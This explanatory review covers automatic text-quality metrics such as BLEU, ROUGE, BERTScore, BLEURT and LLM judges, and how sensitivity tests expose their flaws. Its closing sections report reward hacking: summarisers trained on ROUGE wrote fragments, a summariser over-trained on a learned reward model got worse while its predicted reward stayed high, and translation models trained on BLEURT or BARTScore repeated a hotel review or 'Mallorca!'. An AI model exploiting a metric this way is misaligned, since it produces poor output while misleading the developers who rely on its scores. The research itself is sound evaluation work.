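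In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) asked whether a correct translation scores higher than an incorrect one. One German sentence can be correctly translated as "I focused" or "I've been concentrating", but not as "I've focused me". If "I focused" is the reference, the incorrect translation shares the word "focused" with it, while "I've been concentrating" does not.

BERTScore ranked the correct translation first in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. BLEU did no better than random scoring, which would succeed about 38% of the time because most cases included two incorrect translations. BERTScore was right every time when the error was choosing the wrong sense of a word, but only 43% of the time when the error involved function words, such as prepositions, and 40% when it involved punctuation. Some of these categories may have had as few as five examples, so the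 percentages are rough. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore detects errors in important content words well but is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the candidate closely resembles the reference.

Negation had a fairly small effect on BERTScore when Koch and colleagues negated sentences in their news texts. The average rescaled score was still between 0.81 and 0.86. BLEU scores were in the same range, so the embeddings gave no clear advantage over counting matching words on this test. The program that inserted the negations was experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence, and nobody rated how much the meaning had changed. Dropping words had a much larger effect, and BERTScore fell to nearly zero as more words were removed.

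*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested several Indian languages and found that negation lowered BERTScore markedly in Tamil and Telugu but much less in the others.

### Why cutting off the end can go unpunished

He et al. also tested what happens when a summary stops too early. They used 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, treated one summary as the candidate and the other ten as references, and cut more and more from the end of the candidate. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough to offset the loss, so F1 didn't fall.

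They think this happens because summaries of the same article tend to agree at the beginning and differ later. The ending matches the references less well than the rest, so removing it raises the average. When they cut translations of single sentences instead, BERTScore fell, because the two human translations of each sentence were so similar that the missing words were easy to detect.

He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in F1. More weight on recall would help penalize cut-off summaries, but it would also penalize padding even less, since the copied articles scored well on recall. Developers have to decide which fault their systems are more likely to have.

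BERTScore fell as He and colleagues negated more sentences, so it passed their test for negation after failing the one for truncation. They checked only whether the score moved in the right direction, so a drop of 0.01 would be enough to pass even when a sentence's meaning had been reversed.

They also wrote a program to search for damaging edits that BERTScore wouldn't penalize. It found some, such as changing *seven* coworkers to *eight* and *he* to *they*. But when they tried to turn these edits into general rules and apply them to a whole dataset, the approach stopped working. How much BERTScore penalizes a wrong number or pronoun therefore varies from sentence to sentence.

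Exact matching can be the better choice when a summary should reproduce its source. Zmandar and colleagues damaged summaries of company reports at regular intervals and checked whether the intact version scored higher. BERTScore scored it higher in 61% of cases when they dropped words, 63% when they swapped neighbouring words and 67% when they replaced words with a language model's guesses. ROUGE-2 did so in 96%, 100% and 99% of cases. The reference summaries were passages copied from the reports, which favors ROUGE. The language model's guesses also fit the context, so their embeddings were probably close to those of the original words.

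### How a metric can be too lenient and too harsh

BERTScore can be too lenient with errors and too harsh on good translations in the same dataset. The 560 translations that Zhang and colleagues ranked, with 1 being the closest to the reference, include examples of both problems.

| Reference | Candidate | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| … lack of knowledge of the German language | … lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 |
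| On Monday night Hungary closed … | Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed … | 413 | 135 |
| There are, indeed, multiple variables at play. | In fact, several variables play a role. | 30 | 446 |
| … about 5ft 11in tall | … about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 |

The first two candidates contain factual errors, but most of their words closely match the reference. The other two reword their references with little change in meaning. A factual error usually affects one or two tokens, while rewording slightly lowers the similarity of many. Because BERTScore averages over tokens, rewording often lowers the score more.

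This is why a stricter cut-off doesn't help. Any cut-off high enough to reject the translation about English would also reject the one about several variables.

In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) looked for cases where metrics penalize translations too harshly. They made small edits to about 19,000 German-to-English translations using four automatic methods. They kept an edited translation if it still read fairly fluently but its score had fallen by more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). People then rated how well a sample of the original and edited translations preserved the meaning.

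Huang and Baldwin tested BERTScore and two metrics trained on human ratings, BLEURT and COMET. They used four editing methods on translations from three years, giving 36 combinations of metric, method and year. In 25 of them, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. Some excess was likely because they had selected edits that caused a large fall in the score. The study shows that such cases are easy to find, not that they are typical. For BERTScore, the most effective editing method found one for about 99% of the translations.

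BERTScore also gave contradictory scores in some cases. It rated an original translation and its edited version as nearly the same, but rated the edited version clearly lower when it compared each with the reference. The most effective method found such edits for 2.6% to 5.8% of sentences, depending on the year. The cut-offs for "nearly the same" and "clearly lower" were close together, at 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, so some of these contradictions are mild.

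### Scoring by what follows from what

Two sentences can be similar and still contradict each other, so improving the matching may never solve the problem with negation. Chen and Eger argued in *MENLI* (2023) that similarity is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a report of 50,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, translated as "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia". The two are very similar in topic and vocabulary, but the translation is wrong.

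One proposal is to score text using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained for this task assigns a probability to each of the three answers. For translation, the score is the probability that one text follows from the other, averaged over both directions. A candidate that adds a claim no longer follows from the reference, and the reference no longer follows from a candidate that leaves a claim out.

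In principle, this ranks the committee sentences correctly. The rewording (A) and the reference imply each other, if the reader knows that the members are the committee. The plain fragment (C) follows from the reference but doesn't imply it, so it should get about half the credit. An empty opening should make little difference because it adds no claim about the committee, though a strict model might not accept that "important to note" follows from the reference. The reversal (B) contradicts the reference and should score close to zero.

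To test the idea, Chen and Eger gave each metric a reference and two candidates, a paraphrase and a near copy with an error in it. For a reference about trade of more than $100 billion, the paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars" and the near copy has "$814 billion". The test covered three kinds of fluency errors and nine kinds of content errors, including negation, wrong names and wrong numbers.

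| Metric | Paraphrase scored higher, all errors | Content errors only | Correlation with human ratings of single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.380 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| Inference, RoBERTa model | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| Inference, DeBERTa model | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 |

BLEU was right less often than the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually scored the false near copy higher. Inference detected false content much better, but it was mostly no better than guessing on fluency errors.

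BERTScore's accuracy depends heavily on the test's design. Chen and Eger note that another team had found accuracies above 95% for most recent metrics, including BERTScore. That team compared a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so the better candidate usually also shared more words with the reference. In Chen and Eger's test, the better candidate shares fewer words with it. BERTScore can therefore do well when two candidates differ only by the error and badly when one of them is a real rewording.

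The last column shows that inference alone agreed with human ratings of ordinary translations less well than BERTScore did. One likely reason is that inference models are built to sort sentence pairs into categories, while translation quality is a matter of degree. A translation with one small slip and one with several may both fail to follow from the reference, but people would rate them differently.

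Combining inference with BERTScore worked better than using either alone. Chen and Eger put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave inference a weight of 0.2 and BERTScore a weight of 0.8. Compared with BERTScore alone, accuracy on their test rose by about 24% and correlation with human ratings by about 4%.

For summaries, inference was already competitive on its own. One of the two models outperformed nearly every other metric on a standard collection of human ratings when it compared summaries with references. The models did worse when they compared a summary with the whole article, because they had been trained only on short sentences.

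## How sensitivity tests work and what they have found

A sensitivity test makes the same change to hundreds of texts and measures how much their scores change. This shows how often and how badly a metric fails on real texts, which worked examples like the committee sentences cannot show. The tests most relevant to rewording and padding use peer reviews of scientific papers. In one, rewording the reviews lowered their BLEU scores more than three times as much as deleting half their sentences.

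### Scoring each text twice

To test a metric's sensitivity, researchers score a text against a reference, change the text in one known way, score the new version against the same reference, and take the difference between the scores. They repeat this for every text in a dataset. Because the topic, the reference and the original writer stay the same, a consistent difference must come from the change.

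Metrics use different scales, so the raw differences aren't comparable. A drop of 0.02 is large for unrescaled BERTScore and trivial for an LLM judge that grades from 0 to 10. The usual solution is the standardised mean difference,

(average score after − average score before) / spread,

where the spread combines the standard deviations before (s) and after (t) the change:

spread = √((s² + t²) / 2).

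Suppose four reviews score 20, 20, 40 and 40, and after a rewrite they score 15, 15, 35 and 35. The average falls from 30 to 25, the standard deviation is 10 both times, and the standardised mean difference is −5/10 = −0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average changed text scores lower than about 69% of the originals at −0.5, and lower than about 84% at −1. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect.

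Scoring the same texts before and after a change makes the test very sensitive. In the example, every review lost exactly 5 points, so the drop is clear even though the reviews' scores differ from each other by up to 20 points. Comparing 300 original reviews with rewrites of 300 other reviews would give a margin of error of about ±0.16 on the standardised difference. With the same 300 reviews scored before and after the change, *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* reports margins as small as ±0.02. Even tiny shifts can therefore be statistically significant, so the size of a shift matters as well as its p-value.

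### Test suites that count correct rankings

A simpler measure, used in many tests of translation metrics, is how often the metric scores an original translation above a damaged copy. Researchers call collections of these pairs challenge sets. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) describes several, including DEMETR and ACES, both from 2022, and WMT competition sets that test negation, names and words swapped for their opposites.

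Most of these pairs are only one or two sentences long. Dahan and colleagues therefore built a set for whole documents, with changes such as repeating, removing or shuffling sentences. They found that reference-based metrics depend too much on shared words. Access to a reference could make a metric worse at detecting errors that show up only across sentences, such as a term that changes halfway through a document.

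Counting how often a metric ranks texts correctly needs no assumptions about the metric's scale, but it ignores the size of a drop, which the human ratings collected by Sai and colleagues take into account. The standardised difference measures the size of a shift, but only relative to the spread of the metric's own scores, so it doesn't measure how much quality a text has lost.

### Checking that an edit does its job

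Deletions are the easiest edits to trust. In the peer-review test by Xu and colleagues, a program split each section of a review at full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and line breaks, then removed every second sentence. The researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to fill the gaps with sentences that fit the style but contribute no significant information.

A rewrite is harder to verify because every sentence changes. The researchers told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to keep each review's structure and content, correct its grammar and make it sound more natural. They report no human check of the results, so the claim that the meaning stayed the same depends on the models having followed the instructions. If a model dropped a criticism, part of any fall in the score would be due to the missing content.

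The padding consisted mainly of fixed introductions to each section, with wording such as "provides an overview of the key contributions, methodologies, and findings". One introduction also included two strengths and two weaknesses that GPT-4o had taken from the review itself. Repeating these points adds nothing for a reader, but it may produce more matches in a metric than a purely generic sentence would.

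In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, a study of LLM judges, three graduate students in computer science compared 50 rewritten reviews with the originals, with two students rating each pair. The students' average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5. In 94% of the judgments, they said that the two versions would give a paper's authors essentially the same feedback. The other 6% could explain only a very small shift in scores.

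Human checks sometimes show that an edit changes more than intended. Dahan and colleagues wanted some edits to make a document inconsistent while leaving each sentence acceptable when read alone. They filtered out edits that changed too much or nothing at all, then had people read a sample. The large majority of sentences were still acceptable for most types of edit, but only 54% were for changes of tense in one translation system's output. A metric could therefore pass that part of the test by detecting a bad sentence, without detecting any inconsistency between sentences.

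### Rewriting, deletion and padding in peer reviews

Xu and colleagues chose 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and randomly picked three human reviews of each. They used one as the candidate and the other two as references. This is an unusual use of the metrics, since two honest reviews of a paper can raise entirely different points. But the references stay the same before and after each change to the candidate, so a good metric's score should still change more when content is lost than when the wording is new.

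The table gives the standardised mean differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change to the review | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | −0.975 (−1.020 to −0.930) | +0.028 (0.009 to 0.047) | +0.134 (0.113 to 0.155) |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.1 | −0.920 (−0.971 to −0.870) | +0.120 (0.080 to 0.160) | +0.063 (0.032 to 0.093) |
| Padded with introductions | −0.165 (−0.230 to −0.101) | −0.196 (−0.241 to −0.151) | +0.064 (0.042 to 0.086) |
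| Every other sentence deleted | −0.282 (−0.346 to −0.218) | −0.073 (−0.122 to −0.025) | −0.100 (−0.131 to −0.069) |
| Deleted sentences replaced with empty ones | +0.016 (−0.013 to 0.046) | +0.091 (0.062 to 0.121) | −0.188 (−0.222 to −0.155) |
| Replaced by a review based on the abstract alone | −0.692 (−0.778 to −0.607) | +0.022 (−0.054 to 0.098) | +0.840 (0.769 to 0.910) |

BLEU fell most when GPT-4o reworded a real review, the change that should have mattered least. Rewording lowered the score 3.5 times as much as deleting every other sentence. It also lowered the score more than replacing the review with one that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from only the paper's abstract.

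BLEU seems to drop after deletion largely because the text gets shorter. When GPT-4o filled the gaps with sentences that added no content, the drop disappeared, even though the reviews still lacked half of what the reviewer had written. This is consistent with BLEU's brevity penalty, which lowers the score of text that is shorter than its reference.

ROUGE-L scores changed little in any of the tests. Padding caused the largest change, a drop more than twice as large as the one from deletion. The average score rose slightly when empty sentences replaced real ones, and reviews based on abstracts scored about the same as the real reviews.

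Abstract-only reviews scored much higher on BERTScore than real ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average abstract-only review would outscore 80% of the real reviews. This may be because abstract-only reviews stay close to the paper's topic and general claims, which most referees also summarise, while a real review spends many of its words on points that no other referee raises. Deleting sentences lowered BERTScore, as it should, but by less than a GPT-4o rewrite raised it. Xu and colleagues ran BERTScore on a newer embedding model for this test, so the exact figures may not apply to the usual version.

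### Why restaurant reviews gave a different result

Rewriting did not always lower BLEU. Xu and colleagues repeated most of the tests on Yelp reviews of at least 1,000 characters, covering 300 restaurants. On these reviews, a GPT-4o rewrite raised BLEU slightly, by 0.100, and a Llama rewrite had no clear effect.

The difference may come partly from formatting. Every ICLR 2023 review has the same four headings, such as "Clarity, Quality, Novelty And Reproducibility", so any two reviews share several long matches. If the models shortened the headings or changed their capitalization when rewriting the reviews, BLEU would no longer count those matches, even where the prose stayed close to the original. Restaurant reviews have no fixed headings, so their scores wouldn't fall for this reason. The study doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the fall of 0.975 overstates how much BLEU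 penalizes rewording.

Xu and colleagues also ran a more severe test of content on the restaurant data, replacing each review with one of a different restaurant. This lowered BLEU by 0.231 and ROUGE-L by 0.345. Removing half the sentences had lowered them more, by 0.348 and 0.677, so both metrics scored half a review of the right restaurant lower than a full review of the wrong one. BERTScore ranked the two correctly, falling by 0.722 for the wrong restaurant and 0.318 for the missing sentences.

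### Why a ban on increases isn't enough

Xu and colleagues count a metric as robust if neither rewriting nor padding significantly raises its score. They tested two kinds of rewriting and one kind of padding on ICLR reviews. BLEU passed all three tests because its scores fell each time. ROUGE-L failed both rewriting tests, and BERTScore failed all three. Xu and colleagues describe their own two metrics as the only ones without a significant increase, but their figures show no significant increase for BLEU either.

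This rule makes sense if the aim is to stop cheating, since nobody would rewrite a review to lower its score. But an honest reviewer who uses a language model to correct their English would lose nearly one standard deviation under BLEU. A test must also reject large decreases to protect that reviewer.

An equivalence test passes a metric only if there is evidence that its scores stay nearly the same. This is sounder than passing any metric that shows no significant change in either direction, because a study of ten reviews would rarely find a significant change, so almost every metric would pass.

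The researcher first chooses a tolerance, the largest average shift in score that would be harmless. One test then checks whether the data rule out a shift below the negative of the tolerance, and another checks whether they rule out a shift above the tolerance. A metric passes only if both are ruled out, which means the whole confidence interval must lie between the two limits. A small study has a wide interval and therefore fails, so a metric cannot pass merely because there is too little data to detect a shift.

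A tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations reverses the verdicts on the ICLR rewrites. BLEU fails by a wide margin because its intervals lie around −0.9 and −1, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore pass because their increases, though significant, are small.

That doesn't make them good measures of content. Their intervals for deleting every other sentence also lie within ±0.2, so by the same standard they barely respond to the loss of half a review. We therefore have to divide each metric's response to rewording by its response to lost content. For GPT-4o rewrites, the ratio is 3.5 for BLEU, 1.3 for BERTScore and 0.4 for ROUGE-L. For Llama rewrites, it is 3.3 for BLEU, 0.6 for BERTScore and 1.6 for ROUGE-L. A good measure of content would have a ratio close to zero, and none of the three does for both models.

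### Testing 29 judges for stability

*Judging a Review by its Cover* applied a two-sided test to LLM judges, which grade a review for qualities such as fairness, depth or helpfulness. The test covered 29 scores from four earlier systems for evaluating peer reviews, excluding those meant to measure writing style. The data were 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and 4,044 rewrites of them by language models.

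The study first used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to see whether rewriting shifted each score. This test ranks the score changes by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. If four scores change by +1, −2, +3 and +4, the ranks are 1 to 4, the increases add up to 8 and the decreases to 2. When rewriting has no systematic effect, the two sums should be about equal. The test doesn't require the changes to follow a bell curve, so it suits judges that give whole-number grades.

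An equivalence test then checked whether the average shift was small enough to ignore. Because 29 tests at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false alarms by chance, the study divided that level by 29 and required a p-value below 0.0017 for both kinds of test.

A score can pass one test and fail another. The table shows examples of different outcomes, with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, as the judge.

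| Score | Scale | Average change | Tolerance | Shift detected | Shown to be stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 to 5 | +0.383 | 0.082 | yes | no |
| Analytical depth | 1 to 10 | −1.192 | 0.156 | yes | no |
| Comparison with the literature | 0 to 1 | +0.051 | 0.090 | yes | no |
| Relevance | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | 0.026 | yes | yes |
| Number of insights | no upper limit | −0.356 | 1.058 | no | yes |

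Rewriting shifted 23 of the 29 scores, and only seven passed the equivalence test for stability. Relevance is in both groups because its shift was real but negligible. The score for comparison with the literature failed the equivalence test even though its average change was within the tolerance, because the data couldn't rule out a change beyond the tolerance with enough confidence. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, 24 of the 29 scores got the same classification.

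The stable scores mostly come from counting or identifying specific things in a review, such as insights or criticisms of the methods. Scores for broad judgments, such as fairness and comprehensiveness, changed the most. A criticism of the sample size still counts as one criticism after a rewrite, but smooth prose can influence the overall impression a judge has to form to grade fairness.

Whether scores rose or fell depended on the system. RottenReviews, which grades reviews on broad qualities, gave the rewrites higher scores. ScholarPeer, which compares each review with one by a human, gave them lower scores on all five of its measures, by up to 1.192 points on a ten-point scale. All five measures would have passed a test that checked only for increases.

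### A tolerance that rewards noise

The study set each score's tolerance at 0.2 times the standard deviation of that score's paired differences. The same rule therefore works for scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, but metrics whose differences vary more get a wider tolerance.

Suppose rewriting lowers the average score by 5 points under two metrics. Under the first, every review's score drops by about 5 points, so the score changes hardly vary, the tolerance is close to zero, and the metric fails. Under the second, half the reviews lose 35 points and the other half gain 25. These changes have a standard deviation of 30, which gives a tolerance of 6, so the second metric passes with enough reviews even though it is far less reliable for any single review.

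The same thing happens in the real data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.090 for the comparison with the literature score and 0.014 for a score for actionability. An average shift of 0.05 would be acceptable for the first but not the second, only because the first is noisier. The count of insights passed even though its differences have a standard deviation of 5.3, which means a rewrite can easily add or remove several insights from one review's count. These changes nearly cancel out over the whole dataset, so they matter little to a developer comparing averages over hundreds of reviews, but they make the count too dependent on luck for a conference to use in rewarding individual reviewers.

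Whether the older metrics pass also depends on the tolerance. If the ICLR intervals above each rest on 300 reviews, the paired differences after a GPT-4o rewrite have a standard deviation of about 0.17 for ROUGE-L and 0.19 for BERTScore, in the units of the table. With a tolerance of a fifth of the standard deviation, or about 0.03 for ROUGE-L and 0.04 for BERTScore, neither metric would pass, though both did with a tolerance of 0.2.

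It would be better to set the tolerance independently of how much the metric's scores fluctuate, so that erratic scores don't widen it. A researcher could fix it in points before the experiment, or set it at a small fraction of the score drop caused by a serious loss of content.

The results also look more certain than they are, because the study treats the 4,044 pairs as separate observations even though each original review appears in six of them. If the judge gave one original an unusually low score, all six differences calculated from it would be too high. Accounting for this would not overturn the findings on the largest shifts, but it might change some borderline classifications.

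### Results on seven datasets

A 2026 follow-up to the ICLR 2023 test, by the same group, covered three datasets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. It ran BERTScore on RoBERTa-large, the usual model for English. On reviews from ICLR 2026, reviews written from the abstract alone again scored higher than the real ones, by 0.84 standard deviations, so the earlier result wasn't specific to the newer embedding model used earlier. Compressing the reviews to about a tenth of their length raised BERTScore even more, by 1.33 standard deviations.

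Rewriting lowered ROUGE-L on six of the seven datasets, by between 0.09 for news summaries and 1.97 for students' reviews of project proposals. On the ICLR reviews it fell by 0.98, although it had risen slightly in the earlier test. The new instructions allowed the model to reorganise a review as well as reword it, which can reduce the number of matches under ROUGE-L. BERTScore changed less, by between −0.58 and +0.13.

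In the seventh dataset, which consisted of students' reviews of each other's work in several classes, rewriting raised both older metrics. The ± values are 95% margins of error.

| Change to the student reviews | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | +0.68 ± 0.13 | +0.47 ± 0.13 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Opinion reversed | +0.63 ± 0.11 | +0.28 ± 0.13 | −0.06 ± 0.19 |
| Padding | +0.41 ± 0.16 | +0.48 ± 0.14 | +0.10 ± 0.18 |
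| Compressed to about a tenth | −2.18 ± 0.20 | −2.43 ± 0.17 | +0.19 ± 0.19 |

BLEU rose about as much when a model reversed the reviewer's opinion as when it preserved it. BERTScore did not clearly change in either case. BLEU and ROUGE-L seem to respond to the length of the text. Padding raised both scores here, though it had lowered both on the ICLR 2023 reviews. The earlier arithmetic on padding would explain the increase if the students' reviews were shorter than their references.

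### Correlations that change sign

Researchers usually run sensitivity tests alongside a comparison with human ratings. Both rounds of tests used Spearman's correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

In the first round, Xu and colleagues used reviews of 30 project proposals. Students in a machine-learning course wrote the reviews, and an instructor graded each one A, B or C. The 2026 tests included a dataset from the same source, along with student reviews from several classes, news summaries and answers to medical questions.

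| Texts | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of project proposals, 2025 result | 0.023 | −0.244 | −0.061 |
| Reviews of project proposals, 2026 result | 0.256 | 0.167 | −0.063 |
| Student reviews from several classes | −0.332 | −0.244 | −0.133 |
| News summaries | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.252 |
| Answers to medical questions | 0.127 | 0.151 | 0.166 |

For the project proposals, reviews with better grades tended to have lower ROUGE-L scores in the 2025 results and higher ones in the 2026 results. The data are very probably the same, since the 2025 p-values fit a sample of 165 reviews, the number in the 2026 dataset. BLEU's correlation with the grades also rose, from almost zero to 0.256, while BERTScore's hardly changed.

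The choice of references may explain part of this. In 2025, each review's score was its average similarity to all the other reviews of the same proposal. In 2026, the default was a single reference, so a review's score depended more on which other student's review it was compared with. The value −0.244 also appears twice, once for the project proposals in 2025 and once for the other student reviews in 2026. That may be a coincidence, or one of the figures may be in the wrong place. Until someone recomputes them, neither sign is reliable, and developers shouldn't use ROUGE-L to rank reviews of this kind.

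Even the more consistent correlations are weak. The highest in the table is 0.256, and all three metrics have a negative correlation on at least one set of student reviews. None of the metrics would be a good substitute for an instructor's grades, even if no one tried to game them.

### What a fixed list of changes misses

A sensitivity test covers only the changes its designers thought of. The rewrites came from a few models with a few sets of instructions, and the padding was mostly the same handful of sentences. A different prompt can change the result, as happened with the ICLR reviews when the model was free to reorganise them. The tests also make one change at a time, but someone trying to raise a score could combine several, for example by adding filler and then moving the text most likely to match to the front.

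Searching for harmful edits can reveal failures that a fixed list of edits misses. For instance, He and colleagues found that BERTScore failed to detect wrong numbers and pronouns only in particular sentences. A system that can choose a different edit for each sentence would find such failures, which a test that averages over the dataset would miss.

Even if rewriting doesn't raise scores on average, a writer can produce several rewrites and submit only the one that scores best. The highest of six independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. For the count of insights, which passed the stability test, the average change was −0.356 and the standard deviation was 5.3. Choosing the best of six rewrites could therefore raise a review's count by about six even if the review contains no new insights. The real gain is probably smaller, because rewrites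 of the same review aren't independent. The writer doesn't need to know how the metric works, but must be able to score several versions before submitting one.

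## What happens when systems are optimised for the score

Submitting the best-scoring of six rewrites is a simple form of optimisation. Developers do the same on a much larger scale when they use a metric to train a system or to choose its outputs. The process keeps whatever raises the score, so it can exploit the metric's flaws without anyone knowing what they are. In several early experiments this made the text worse, sometimes disastrously, but in 2025 researchers used BLEU to train models that followed instructions well.

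### How a score becomes a reward

The simplest method is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the system. The system writes N candidates for the same input, a program scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

A text generator usually learns by predicting each next word of a reference. BLEU and ROUGE can't directly replace this objective, because a tiny change to the model's parameters usually leaves its words, and therefore its score, unchanged, so the score can't be used to tell which changes would help. Reinforcement learning can still train a model on the score through trial and error. The model writes a text, a program scores it, and training makes the text more probable if it beat a baseline and less probable if it didn't.

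Minimum risk training is a close relative that works on a set of candidates for each input. It adjusts the model's probabilities to raise the expected score, which is

the sum, over the candidates, of probability × score.

Suppose a model writes the plain committee fragment (C) 60% of the time and the padded one (D) 40% of the time. Their BLEU scores are 0.301 and 0.351, so the expected score is 0.321. The model can raise this to 0.351 by always writing the padded version. Training it to maximise BLEU would therefore teach it to exploit the brevity penalty by padding, even without any explicit information about the penalty.

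### Why optimisation finds weaknesses nobody listed

Think of a score as the text's real quality plus an error made by the metric. Picking the highest score favours good texts, but it also favours texts with a large error in their favour. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the share of the gain in score that reflects real quality is

q² / (q² + e²),

where q is the spread of quality among the candidates and e the spread of the errors. When the two spreads are equal, half the gain is real. When quality varies only a third as much as the errors do, a tenth of it is.

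A metric that is a useful guide for a poor system, whose outputs range from sensible to hopeless, can therefore be a bad guide for a good system, whose outputs are all about equally good.

In this simple model, more searching never makes the chosen text worse on average, but the score overstates its quality by more and more. Quality falls when the highest scores belong to bad texts, such as strings of likely words that no person would write. A tester who makes a fixed list of edits to human texts may never find such strings, but a system in training can move towards them in thousands of small steps, each of which raises the score a little.

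### Higher ROUGE, worse summaries

The early experiments used systems that are long out of date, but they still demonstrate the problem most clearly. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a neural network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. They first taught it to predict the reference summaries word by word, then continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. The baseline for each article was the summary the model produced by always choosing the most probable next word. A third version combined the two kinds of training.

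For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. One was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start a Grand Prix. It seems to credit Button with another driver's results, then breaks into "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and a few stray words and full stops. It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the summary from the model trained only on word prediction. Fragments like these can raise the score because, at this level, adding words increases F1 if about a quarter of them match the reference summary.

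The problems depended on the version of ROUGE. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly all the summaries ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

Adding word prediction back into training fixed this, because a model that must also predict human sentences is penalised for writing fragments. The combined version kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and got the highest human ratings of the three. ROUGE therefore rose when the summaries improved but rose further when they got much worse, so nobody could have told from the scores alone where the improvement stopped.

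In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with a reward learned from people. They collected about 65,000 judgments of which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and used them to train a reward model, a language model that predicts which summary a person would prefer. They then ran best-of-N selection with ROUGE and with several reward models, increased N, and asked people to compare the chosen summaries with those written by the original posters.

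Choosing summaries by ROUGE stopped improving them sooner than choosing by any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level of quality. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human ones. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time. The formula above predicts this if good summaries differ less in quality than mediocre ones.

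The learned reward had a limit too. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of it, light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. To hold training back, they subtracted a penalty from the reward,

reward = reward model's score − β × log(P_new / P_old),

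where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that the original model would hardly ever have written has to earn a much higher score to be worthwhile.

When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the larger of the two main reward models scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them and the edit also made them shorter, it scored the better version higher in 62.6% of cases, while human judges preferred that version in 76.4%. The trained summarisers produced longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced how often people preferred these to human-written ones by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the larger summariser's output about 65% of the time, so most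 of its advantage did not come from length.

### One hotel review for thousands of sentences

Learned metrics can fail far worse than ROUGE. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation models in the usual way, then trained them further with minimum risk training, using a different metric as the reward each time. The metrics included BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings.

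In the English-to-German translation run that used BLEURT, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, and for another 386 it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. This text scored 0.83 on BLEURT against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you." and 0.87 against "123".

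Yan and colleagues traced the text to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The translation model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT's training may have included related material. Testers would be unlikely to check whether a metric gives hotel reviews high scores. The failure also depended on the target language. Optimising for BLEURT caused a similar collapse in translation into Chinese, but in translation into English the other metrics stayed steady or rose.

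BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had a different weakness. One model trained to optimise it output "Mallorca!" over and over for many German sentences. Using only the recall half of BARTScore, Yan and colleagues found padding that a system could add to the end of a correct translation without lowering its score.

Neither BLEU nor BERTScore collapsed, but this is only weak evidence in their favour because training on them hardly changed the models. Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the starting model, and further training didn't raise the BLEU score for English to German. BERTScore peaked after 100 training steps, 0.7% above its starting value, whereas BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps. When a metric's score soon stops rising, the system has little chance to exploit the metric and also learns little from it.

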